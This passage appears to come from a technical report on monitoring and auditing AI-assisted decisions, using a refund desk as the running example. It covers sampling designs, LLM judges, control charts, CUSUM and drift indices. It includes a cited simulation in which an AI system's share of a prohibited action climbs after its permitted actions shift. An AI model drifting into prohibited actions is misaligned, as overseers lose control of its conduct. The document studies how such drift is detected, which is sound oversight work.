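At Pinterest, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4, depending on the policy, compared with weighting by views alone. The company doesn't publish absolute rates, so outsiders can't check the estimates. In a simulation with invented data, the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the estimate stayed correct to within 0.3% but the interval became up to 63% wider, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

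Favoring high-risk cases too strongly, however, can make the estimate less precise. An error that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection adds 1,000 to the estimated total, so a few such errors can dominate the result. A common check is the *effective sample size*, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is each reviewed case's weight in the estimate. It equals the actual sample size when all weights are the same and falls as they become uneven. In the simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the risk score to the fourth power reduced the effective sample size to about 1% of the cases reviewed and made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

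Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared methods for estimating a failure rate with methods for finding failures. They tested 13 selection methods on 17 models that classify computer code, using datasets with known correct answers. Each method chose 200 cases, and they repeated every run 30 times. The table shows some of the results for detecting security vulnerabilities. Every method except simple random sampling used entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its answer.

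| Method | Typical error of estimated accuracy (percentage points) | Failures found in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strata spread across the range of scores | 2.8 | 76 |
| Simple random sampling | 3.4 | 77 |
| Probability proportional to score, repeats allowed | 3.7 | 81 |
| DeepEST, which adapts to the cases chosen so far | 8.7 | 95 |
| RHC sampling, which favours high scores without repeats | 14.6 | 94 |

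DeepEST and RHC sampling found about a quarter more failures than random sampling, but their accuracy estimates were much worse. The stratified method gave the best estimate but found no more failures than random sampling. The middle row suggests that a mild preference for risky cases makes the estimate only slightly worse. Results also depended on the score. With a score based on how much an input differed from the training data, DeepEST found only 71 failures, fewer than random sampling.

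These models were wrong in roughly a third to a half of the vulnerability cases. At a desk with an error rate of about 3%, a good risk score could increase the number of errors found by much more than a quarter, as it did at Pinterest.

### Rare failures and the case for random review

If auditors check 300 random approvals and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%. When each approval has probability p of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. More generally, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/n for a large random sample of n cases with no errors, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. For the desk, a sample of 300 with no errors is still compatible with about 93 wrong refunds a week. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 random cases without an error. The rule also assumes that auditors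 recognise every error they see, and the limit doubles if they miss half.

If 20 of a week's 10,000 proposals lead to bad actions and auditors check a random 3% of all cases, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of about 14%, or 1,400 cases. If 20 new bad actions occur every week, checking 3% of cases each week gives a 91% chance of including at least one within four weeks.

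An average failure rate can also be accurate without revealing where the failures are. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 test prompts to two small language models. For one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150. But of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe answer in the first five, 790 produced at least one in the longer run. This is expected when failures are rare, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing five tries.

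They then trained a model on the short run to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. Checking the riskiest 10% found 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B. Checking a random 10% would find about 10%, so the predictions roughly double the number found, but they still miss about three-quarters or more of the hidden failures. The failure counts are also uncertain, because an automated judge labelled the answers and agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200.

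Some purely random review has to continue alongside targeted review, because a risk score reflects only the errors its builders already know about. Suppose a policy change introduces a new kind of error in 2% of routine refunds, and the score rates all of them as safe. Auditors who read only the highest-scoring cases will never see one. If they also review 100 random cases in the first week, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. Targeted findings alone are also bad data for retraining the score, because they leave out the errors the old score missed.

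The two kinds of review can contribute to the same estimate if the desk fixes the selection rule in advance. For example, auditors could read all of the 100 highest-scoring refunds as one stratum and a random 200 of the rest. The weighting then works as it did for exceptions. If auditors pick files on a hunch, nobody knows the probability of selection, so the desk has to leave those cases out of the estimate.

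### Using a model to grade everything

A language model can grade all 9,200 routine approvals in far less time than auditors would need, but its grades contain errors of their own. In *model-assisted estimation*, people grade a random subset and the difference between their grades and the model's corrects the total:

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ m_i + (1/N) Σ (y_i − m_i) / π_i.

The first sum covers every case, and m_i is the model's grade, its estimate of the probability that case i is an error. The second covers only the cases that people reviewed, with y_i and π_i as before. If the model is too strict on average, the second sum is negative and lowers the estimate. The estimate stays valid even if the model grades poorly, because the desk set the probability of human review.

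Suppose the model flags 460 of the 9,200 routine approvals as errors, or 5%. Auditors check the same random 200 as before, 10 of which the model flagged. Five of the flagged cases are real errors, and the auditors find one more among the other 190. The model therefore flagged 4 more cases than there were errors, or 2% of the sample, and the corrected estimate is 5% − 2% = 3%.

In this case the model's flags haven't made the estimate more precise, because they differed from the auditors' verdicts in six of 200 cases, the same as the number of errors. The desk can make it more precise by converting the flags into probabilities. Half the flagged cases were errors, as was one of the 190 unflagged cases, so each flagged case counts as 0.5 and each unflagged case as 1/190. The estimate is still 3%, but the probabilities account for about 40% of the variation in the auditors' verdicts (R² = 0.40),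 and only the remaining 60% depends on the small sample.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews such a design needs. Let n* be the number of human reviews that would be enough without a model, and N the number of cases the model grades. Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human reviews needed alongside the model:

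n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

In Kim's example, n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.7, so 65 human reviews are enough. The number of human reviews, n, never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many cases the model grades. For the desk's routine approvals, where n* = 200, N = 9,200 and R² = 0.40, the required number of human reviews is 121.

The saving depends on R², which the desk has estimated from only six errors. If the true value were 0.2, 121 reviews would give the precision of about 150 instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. The desk can also concentrate its human reviews where the model is least reliable. With 500 cases in a group where R² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3, Kim finds that 94 reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, match 200 reviews without a model. A badly chosen split, with 150 in the first group and 45 in the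 second, needs 195. But a tailored split saved at most 12.9% compared with a uniform sampling rate in Kim's comparisons. All these figures come from formulas, and Kim did not test them on real reviews.

Choi and colleagues got less encouraging results with a different method. They use human labels only to measure how often a judging model accepts correct answers (s) and incorrect ones (f). If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the true accuracy is (q − f)/(s − f). They tried 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, with one model judging the other's answers. The method would need fewer human labels than a plain random audit for only 6 of those pairs, and for none on the second benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as a random audit.

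The two results are compatible. In Kim's design, the error rate is estimated directly from human verdicts, and the model only adds information. In the method that Choi and colleagues tested, the result depends on how well the judge separates right from wrong answers, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that. At the desk, a model that passed every routine refund would be 97% accurate but would catch none of the wrong decisions.

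When errors are rare, false alarms distort the estimated error rate the most. Suppose a model catches 90% of bad refunds but also flags 5% of good ones. If 3% of refunds are bad, the model would flag 0.9 × 3% + 0.05 × 97%, or about 7.6%, of all refunds. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms, and they estimate its error rates on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample. A convenient set of test cases could give the wrong rates, because the model may do worse on the posts that matter most.

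It is also hard to measure what share of errors the model catches, because an ordinary sample contains so few. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a natural sample of 100 items with two defects, where one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. At the desk, with six errors in 200 routine cases, one miss changes it by 17 points. *Seeded cases*, which have known correct answers and are mixed in with real ones, can supply more errors to test on. The desk also has to repeat the check, since the grading model may drift over time.

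### Outcomes that nobody sees

The designs described so far estimate errors among approvals. Rejections are harder to check because the desk never learns what would have happened if it had paid.

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, and studies that include only those patients can misjudge how accurate a diagnosis is.

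D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. Loan officers had decided on past applications, and the company wanted to know whether an AI system would do better. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had lent money and the system would have refused, but there were no such records when the officers had refused and the system would have lent.

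The refund desk would face the same gap if it asked whether it could do without reviewers. The AI system acting alone would have paid the 700 refunds that reviewers rejected in the baseline week. That would have prevented 700 mistakes if all of those refunds deserved payment, and caused 700 if none did. From outcomes alone, the desk can tell only that its error rate would have been between 7 percentage points lower and 7 points higher.

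Standard statistical corrections often fail here because they give more weight to approved cases that resemble the rejected ones, and there may be no such cases. If reviewers refuse every refund for opened software, for example, there are no approved software refunds to represent the refused ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that these corrections can be ineffective even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. It proposes using cases on which experts decide consistently to fill in some of the missing labels. This helps only if the experts are right, since a shared prejudice would also make their decisions consistent.

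A *blind second review* is the most practical partial remedy for the desk. Auditors mix a random sample of rejected proposals with approved ones and hide the first verdict and the reviewer's name. A second reviewer then judges each case on the evidence saved in the decision record. Suppose the second reviewer approves 10 of 100 rejected proposals. Across the week's 700 rejections, that suggests about 70 are disputed, with a 95% range of roughly 30 to 110. The desk also needs to check rejections to calculate its *miss rate*, the share of all bad proposals that reviewers approve, because that total includes the bad proposals they rejected.

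When two reviewers disagree about a rejection, the second may be the one who is wrong. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with a similar difficulty in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It evaluates predictions with ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain, and otherwise uses experts' judgement of what would have happened, which it treats as imperfect evidence. The desk could likewise report confirmed errors and disputed rejections separately.

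Differences between reviewers are a second source of evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines what can be learned when some decision-makers approve cases that others would refuse. Suppose the desk assigns cases at random, and a strict reviewer approves 90 in every 100 while a lenient one approves 97. If 2 of the strict reviewer's 90 approvals turn out badly and 4 of the lenient one's 97 do, then 2 of the 7 extra approvals were bad. This comparison assumes that the lenient reviewer would approve everything the strict one does, and it provides no evidence about proposals that both would reject.

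A randomised trial can answer the narrower question of how two ways of working differ in their errors. Suppose the desk randomly assigns half its cases to reviewers who see an AI risk score and half to reviewers who don't, so that both groups get about the same mix of good and bad proposals. If the first group approves 50 more good refunds, it must have rejected 50 fewer good ones, even though nobody observed the outcomes of the rejections. D'Amour explains how this identifies the difference in errors. It does not give the number of errors in either group, and the trial can still only put bounds on how an AI system would perform without reviewers. The method also assumes that a refund has the same consequences however the desk reached the decision.

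An organisation can observe the missing outcomes directly only by approving a small random sample of proposals that reviewers would have rejected. A shop might accept the cost of doing this for $20 refunds, and could cap the total amount at risk. The practice would be much harder to justify where a wrong approval could injure someone, and there the organisation has to rely on second opinions.

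## Detecting drift in rates and in the mix of actions

The refund desk can estimate how many approvals were wrong in a given week by checking a random sample. To detect changes in the operation, it has to track that estimate and other figures, such as the approval rate, from week to week and separate real changes from chance variation. It also has to find what caused a real change, because different causes can produce the same rise in a figure.

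### Five sources of drift

| Source | Example at the refund desk | Trace in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A courier starts damaging parcels | More complaints of one kind, while the AI system's proposals on saved test cases stay the same |
| AI system | The vendor replaces the model or edits its prompt | Different proposals on the same saved cases, often from one day to the next |
| Reviewers | Staff come to trust the system | Different verdicts on comparable proposals, shorter review times, growing differences between reviewers |
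| Policy | A manager raises the spending limit | A jump on the day the rule takes effect, for all reviewers at once |
| Judge | The vendor updates the model that grades refunds | Different grades for the same refunds, while people's grades of them stay the same |

The desk measures its decisions with a judge, a model that grades them. If the judge changes, the figures change even though the refunds haven't. The grading model described earlier flagged 7.6% of refunds when 3% were bad. If an update raised the share of good refunds it wrongly flags from 5% to 7%, it would flag 9.5% of all refunds, and the desk would appear to be making more mistakes.

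The traces are not always this distinct. A vendor may move its customers to a new model over several weeks, which looks like gradual drift, while a training session can change every reviewer's habits in one afternoon. The version fields in the decision record help only with changes that somebody recorded, so they won't reveal a model update that the vendor didn't announce.

### Fixed test sets and silent updates

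The desk can catch unannounced updates by saving 500 old complaints with their evidence, resubmitting them to the AI system every week and comparing the new proposals with the old ones. The complaints stay the same, so a change in the proposals has to come from the system. If live proposals change while the test results stay stable, the inputs are the more likely cause.

Language models can give different answers to identical questions, so the desk first has to measure how much the proposals vary when nothing has changed. If repeated runs on the same version differ from the saved proposals in 4% of cases, the desk should expect about 20 differences in 500 cases, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Fifty differences would be strong evidence of an update, but 25 would not. The desk would probably miss an update that affected only 1% of complaints, because it would add only about five differences.

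A test set also becomes outdated as the shop sells new products. The desk can add new cases in a separate block but should keep the old block unchanged for comparison. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants found it hard to keep their monitoring up to date with vendors' rapid releases.

Developers can overlook a decline in their own service too. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse between August and early September. Starting on 5 August, one bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users complained, but Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the model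 often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company said it would make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on its production systems.

With 0.8% of requests affected, about four of the desk's 500 test cases would have gone to the wrong servers, and some of those might still have produced the right proposal. The desk would have missed the bug altogether if its test cases took a different route from live complaints.

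### Control charts and the choice of baseline

A *control chart* plots a figure over time between limits that chance alone rarely exceeds. Walter Shewhart invented it at Bell Labs in the 1920s for use in manufacturing. For a proportion, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits as

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the baseline proportion and n is the number of cases in each period. The square root is the standard deviation of one period's figure, written σ, which is why engineers call these three-sigma limits. For the desk, p is 0.93 and n is 10,000, so σ is 0.255 percentage points and the limits lie 0.77 points either side of the baseline, at 92.23% and 93.77%.

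Suppose the approval rate climbs steadily from 93% to 97% over 52 weeks. That is about 0.08 percentage points a week, far too little to notice from one week to the next. Whether the chart detects the climb depends on the baseline. A *frozen baseline* stays at 93%, while a *trailing baseline*, here the average of the previous four weeks, rises with the approval rate.

| Week | Approval rate | Above the frozen baseline | Above the trailing baseline |
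|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.38% | 0.38 points | 0.19 points |
| 10 | 93.77% | 0.77 points | 0.19 points |
| 26 | 95.00% | 2.00 points | 0.19 points |
| 52 | 97.00% | 4.00 points | 0.19 points |

The average of the previous four weeks reflects the rate two and a half weeks ago, so the gap is always 2.5 × 0.077, or 0.19 points, which is a quarter of the limit. If the weekly figures followed the trend exactly, the trailing baseline would never raise an alarm, even though rejections would fall by more than half over the year. Random variation might push an occasional week over the limit, but the next weeks would look normal again and the desk would probably dismiss the alarm.

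The trend crosses the limit in week 10 when measured against the frozen baseline, and stays above it. With ordinary random variation, the first alarm usually comes a week or two sooner. A trailing baseline is still useful for spotting sudden changes, such as those caused by a model update, and the desk can easily plot both.

A frozen baseline taken from a single week has its own chance error of about 0.26 points, so ordinary weeks fall outside the three-sigma limits 3.4% of the time instead of the intended 0.27%. Averaging the baseline over eight stable weeks reduces this false-alarm rate to about 0.5%.

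The formula for σ also assumes that decisions are independent. Complaints arrive in clusters, so the approval rate may vary more from week to week than the formula predicts. If its standard deviation was 0.4 points in a stable period, the desk should set the limits at 1.2 points. The steady climb would then take about 16 weeks to cross them.

Seasons cause a similar problem, since complaints after Christmas may differ from those in June. One remedy is to fit a model of the regular pattern and chart only what it doesn't explain. *Integrating Region-Specific SARS-CoV-2 Data for Statistical Wastewater Monitoring* (2025) does this with a standard time-series model before looking for changes in virus levels.

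### Resetting a frozen baseline

A frozen baseline eventually goes out of date. If the shop deliberately raises its spending limit, last year's exception rate is no longer a sensible target, and the chart will raise the same alarm every week. The desk should then set a new baseline, but only after it has explained the change and someone with the authority to accept it has done so. It should not reset the baseline just because time has passed or the alarms are annoying.

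Resetting the baseline after every alarm would turn a frozen baseline into a slow trailing one. In the example, the approval rate crosses the limit in week 10. If the desk responded to each alarm only by adopting the new rate as normal, it would reset the baseline about five times in the year and finish with a 97% approval rate without having investigated anything.

The person who approves a reset should not be the manager whose results the chart measures. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes a governance board that reviews thresholds and authorises changes to the system, and it always measures drift from a fixed starting distribution. The proposal is conceptual and includes no data on how such boards perform. At the refund desk, the risk or audit department could take this role. It would record the date, the reason and the old figure for each reset, and keep the original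 baseline on the chart as a second line to show the total movement.

Sometimes the reference should be a target rather than a past average. University of Minnesota Morris distinguishes between limits calculated from observed data and limits set by a specified standard. If the shop has decided that exceptions should stay below 2% of proposals, the desk can chart them against 2% even if they have been at 3% for years. Against a baseline calculated from those years, 3% would look normal.

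### Cumulative-sum charts

A control chart judges each week separately, so it makes no use of the fact that the approval rate has been slightly high for six weeks in a row. The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations. To detect a rise, the desk calculates

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − K)

each week and investigates when C_t exceeds a threshold H. Here x_t is the week's approval rate and μ₀ is the baseline. K is an allowance that the desk subtracts every week so that chance variation doesn't accumulate, and it is usually half the size of the shift worth detecting. The total never goes below zero, because otherwise a long run of low weeks would build up a reserve and delay the next alarm. A matching chart with the signs reversed detects a fall.

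The wastewater study sets K at 0.5σ and H at 4.5σ. At the desk these settings give K = 0.13 points and H = 1.15 points, so only the part of the approval rate above 93.13% counts towards an alarm.

| Week | Approval rate | Amount above 93.13% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.08% | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 93.15% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 93.23% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 93.31% | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 93.38% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
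| 6 | 93.46% | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 93.54% | 0.41 | 1.31 |

The total passes 1.15 in week 7, three weeks before the approval rate crosses the three-sigma limit. The advantage is larger for a small, lasting jump.

### Quick detection and false alarms

Tightening any chart's limits makes it detect changes sooner but causes more false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms is the *in-control average run length* (ARL₀), the average number of periods between false alarms when nothing has changed. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software guide, gives 370 for the three-sigma chart, because each result has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside the limits by chance. For weekly figures, that means one false alarm every seven years on average, with a 13% chance of at least one in any given year.

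The table below gives the average number of weeks before an alarm if the approval rate jumps and stays at its new level. The control chart here has only its upper limit, which halves its false alarms. The figures come from standard formulas that assume the weeks are independent.

| Lasting rise in the approval rate | Control chart | CUSUM (K = 0.5σ, H = 4.5σ) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 741 weeks | 564 weeks |
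| 0.13 points | 161 weeks | 32 weeks |
| 0.26 points | 44 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 0.51 points | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 1.02 points | 1.2 weeks | 1.9 weeks |

The CUSUM detects small lasting changes much faster than a Shewhart chart and large ones slightly slower, so many organisations run both. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applied both kinds of chart to the times between escalator faults and the times taken for repairs. The CUSUM raised an alarm by the 16th observation, even with a threshold that allows one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart, set to allow one in 50, never raised an alarm because no single observation was extreme enough. This is one example from researchers presenting their own chart, but it agrees with the arithmetic above.

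When the weekly figures meet the formulas' assumptions, raising H reduces false alarms with little added delay in detection. If the desk raised it from 4.5σ to 5.5σ, the average time between false alarms would increase from 564 weeks to about 1,550, and a lasting rise of 0.26 points would take 11 weeks to detect instead of 9.

*KAISEN* (2026) reported less favourable results in a study of auditing clinical risk models for fairness between patient groups. The researchers ran a CUSUM on 48 simulated streams covering 16 diseases and introduced a shift halfway through each.

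| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay in detected cases | False alarms | Streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 1.46 periods | 59 | 11 |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 2.50 periods | 27 | 5 |
| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2.87 periods | 11 | 3 |

The highest threshold removed four-fifths of the false alarms but doubled the delay and missed three more shifts. It still gave a false alarm about every 52 periods. At the lowest threshold, all 59 false alarms came from 11 of the 48 streams, so an organisation with one of those streams would have had far more false alarms than average. It would be wise to run a new chart on old data from a quiet period before relying on it.

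The average delay in the *KAISEN* table leaves out the shifts that the chart missed, so a detector that catches only the easy cases can look fast. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a language model's answer begins to contain invented material, counts each missed case as the longest possible delay. It also adjusts every detector to the same false-alarm rate before comparing speeds. On that basis, adding up evidence in a CUSUM shortened the average delay by 3.4 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), to 12.2. A vendor's claim that its drift detector is fast means little without the false-alarm rate and the number of missed changes.

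### Changes in the mix of actions

The approval rate says nothing about what the AI system is proposing. At the desk, it can propose to refund the customer, replace the goods, escalate the complaint to a specialist or refuse. The *population stability index* (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, summarises how far such a mix has moved:

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i),

where p_i is the share of action i in the baseline period and q_i its share now. The index is zero if the shares are identical. By custom, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate change, and anything higher as a large one.

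| Action | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 60% | 70% | 0.015 |
| Replace | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Escalate | 10% | 5% | 0.035 |
| Refuse | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.061 |

The total of 0.06 falls in the range that analysts call stable, although the system now escalates 500 complaints a week instead of 1,000. The 500 customers whose complaints are no longer escalated each week may not be getting a specialist's attention. On a control chart for escalations alone, σ would be 0.3 points, so the 5-point fall, nearly 17 times σ, would raise an alarm at once. The index is even less sensitive to rare categories. If exceptions rise from 1% of proposals to 4%, an index with two categories, exceptions and all other proposals, reaches only 0.04.

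The customary thresholds also ignore sample size. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of about

(k − 1)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where k is the number of categories and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With 10,000 cases in each, that comes to 0.0006, so 0.06 is a hundred times what chance would produce. With 100 cases in each, the average is 0.06, and the same result would mean nothing. The desk should therefore set its own threshold from past weeks and chart any category it cares about separately.

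The mix of actions can also stay the same while the cases that receive each action change. Suppose the system refuses 500 customers a week both before and after an update, but most of the refusals used to involve opened software and now involve customers who write in a second language. The index stays at zero. As with approval rates, the desk has to split the figures by group to see the change.

### An early-warning experiment

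A change in harmless actions might give advance notice of a harmful one. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation, using a relative of the PSI. Their indicator is

M₂ = 1 − D_JS / ln 2,

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expected and the observed mix. To calculate it, one averages the two mixes category by category and measures how far each lies from that average. M₂ is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have no action in common. The desk's change from 60/25/10/5 to 70/20/5/5 gives 0.989, which again looks reassuring until one compares it with normal variation.

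Each simulated run had 300 steps, with 400 sampled decisions per step spread over eight kinds of action. One kind was prohibited and made up about 1% of decisions at the start. Nothing changed in half of the 200 runs, while drift began between steps 60 and 139 in the other half. For the first 70 steps of drift, the simulation changed only the relative shares of the seven permitted actions. It then raised the prohibited action's share towards 35%. The researchers counted a violation once that share passed 10%.

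They compared M₂ with a monitor that tracked only the prohibited action, after setting both to give false alarms on at most 5% of the unchanged runs. The median alarm came 65 steps before the violation with M₂ and 12 steps before it with the other monitor.

The design largely determines this result. The permitted actions are set to change 70 steps before the prohibited one, and the monitor of prohibited actions receives no data on them. If the prohibited action had risen without an earlier reshuffle of the permitted ones, M₂ would have had no early sign to detect. The unchanged runs also contained no harmless reshuffles, so the 5% false-alarm rate doesn't include alarms caused by a new product line or a seasonal rush. At a real desk, such false alarms would probably be much more common than warnings of later harm.

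De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately constructed the regime, and claim only that M₂ can warn earlier when the mix of actions changes first. They have not yet compared it with simpler methods that use the same information, such as the PSI or a CUSUM on several categories at once. The method's value depends on how often real AI systems change their mix of permitted actions before they start taking prohibited ones, which nobody knows.

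### Repeated looks and many metrics

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. If the desk tests the approval rate every week at the 5% level and the underlying rate never changes, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Retesting the running total after each new batch doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who retests for long enough will eventually get a significant result by chance.

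*Anytime-valid* tests remain valid however often the data are checked. The likelihood ratio from the discussion of single decisions provides one. Each approval multiplies the total by 1.043 and each rejection by 0.429. If the approval rate is still 93%, the average multiplier is 0.93 × 1.043 + 0.07 × 0.429 = 1, so the total does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The desk can therefore check after every decision, stop at any time, and treat a total of 100 as an alarm, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

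This test is designed to detect a rate of 97%. Its total tends to fall if the true rate is below about 95.3%, so it would usually miss a lasting rise to 94%. The desk can run several versions aimed at different rates and use the average of their totals, which keeps the guarantee. With four versions, one of them has to reach 400 to raise the alarm by itself, which takes somewhat longer.

A late change is a more serious difficulty. After a year at 93%, the total would be so close to zero that it would need about 68 weeks at 97% to recover. For continuous monitoring, the desk needs a method that in effect starts afresh all the time, as the CUSUM does when it returns to zero. One version calculates

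R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × L_n

after each decision, where L_n is that decision's likelihood ratio, and raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold A. The average time to a false alarm is then at least A decisions. With A at 3.7 million, or 370 weeks' work, the desk would detect a jump to 97% after roughly 1,000 decisions, less than a day's work if it operates five days a week. But it can no longer promise that a false alarm will probably never happen. Over a long enough period one will.

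Both guarantees require the baseline to be right and each decision to have a 93% probability of approval regardless of earlier decisions. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee that holds even when results depend on each other in unknown ways. The method calculates a p-value for each period, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed, and raises an alarm when the p-value is α or lower. The average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α periods with well-behaved data, and at least (1 + 1/α)/2 with no assumption about dependence. For α = 0.0027, the guaranteed minimum average falls from 370 weeks to about 186.

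Watching more metrics produces more false alarms. If the desk watches 40 metrics on three-sigma charts, it should expect five to six false alarms a year and a 10% chance of at least one in any week. Dividing α by 40 prevents this but makes real changes harder to detect. *False discovery rate* control is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The desk sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is no greater than kq/m, and investigates the first k metrics. In the standard version, if the metrics are independent, on average at most a share q of these alarms will be false.

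Suppose q is 10% and the five smallest of the 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.001, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.012, with none of the others below its limit. The limits for those five are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the desk investigates all five metrics. Dividing a 5% level by 40 would give a limit of 0.00125 and leave only two to investigate. *Statistical process control via p-values* cites research from 2009 that used this method to monitor several processes at once. The simplest approach is to choose a handful of figures that can trigger an investigation and use the rest only to help explain an alarm.

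### Outcomes that arrive late

A chart of mistakes would be more useful than a chart of approvals, but the desk learns about many mistakes only weeks later, so recent work would look better than it is.

Suppose 3% of approved refunds are wrong, and the desk discovers 40% of those errors within four weeks and nearly all within six months. Last month's refunds will show an error rate of 1.2%, while refunds from a year ago show about 3%. A manager who plots both on one chart will see an improvement that hasn't happened. The desk should compare refunds of the same age, for instance by plotting the errors found within four weeks of each week's refunds. This comparison can still mislead if the desk starts finding errors faster or slower, for example because the warehouse checks returns sooner.

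The comparison also can't raise an alarm until four weeks after a change. A small random audit each week is quicker because auditors judge the cases themselves, but each sample contains few errors. With 200 routine approvals and an error rate of 3%, auditors expect six errors, and the three-sigma limit is 13.2. If the error rate doubled, they would find about 12, and the chart would raise an alarm in only one week out of three. Because such counts are small and skewed, false alarms above the upper limit are more than twice as common as the formula suggests. The desk could set the limit using exact binomial probabilities and use a CUSUM to add up the evidence over several weeks.

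Until the final outcomes are known, early signs such as second complaints or disputed payments can provide some of the missing information. The desk has to keep checking these signs against the final outcomes, because a new complaint form could change the number of complaints without any change in the refunds.

### Checking the judge every week

If a model grades the decisions, the desk needs evidence that its grading has stayed the same. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks this. Netflix uses a language model to write short explanations of why it recommends a film or series, and other models to judge whether each explanation is good enough to show. A judge can send an explanation back for revision up to three times, after which the system drops it.

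Each week Netflix draws about 300 explanations and at least three people rate each one. The sample covers explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or failed, and it favours newer titles, where problems are most likely. The company keeps the sampling scheme fixed so that it can compare one week with another. The majority verdict of the raters counts as correct. Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against that verdict, for example on the share of bad explanations they reject, and raises an alert if

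judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

The limit therefore changes with the difficulty of the sample. If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations, the average is 90%, the standard deviation is 5 points and the judge has to catch at least 80%. The limit is lower in weeks when the raters disagree more. This avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find hard, but it can hide a decline. If the raters caught 98%, 90% and 70%, the limit would fall to about 57%, and a judge that missed four in ten bad explanations would pass. A standard deviation based on three people is a very rough estimate, and one careless rater can lower the limit considerably. The desk could guard against this by adding a fixed minimum score.

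During a five-week test with tens of millions of Netflix members, the judges stayed within the limit on every measure, including for new titles. No alert was raised, so the automatic retuning that should follow one has never run in live operation. Kong and colleagues also say that their experiments lasted months, not years, so it is unclear how well the checks would work under slow drift. Because the limit is tied to the raters' verdicts, it would not reveal whether the raters and the judge had gradually become lenient together. A fixed set of explanations with verdicts from an earlier year would provide a check for this shared change.

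Comparing the judge's verdicts with the human ratings also helps to show whether the judge or the model that writes the explanations has changed. Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the writing model has become worse, but a stricter judge would produce the same fall.

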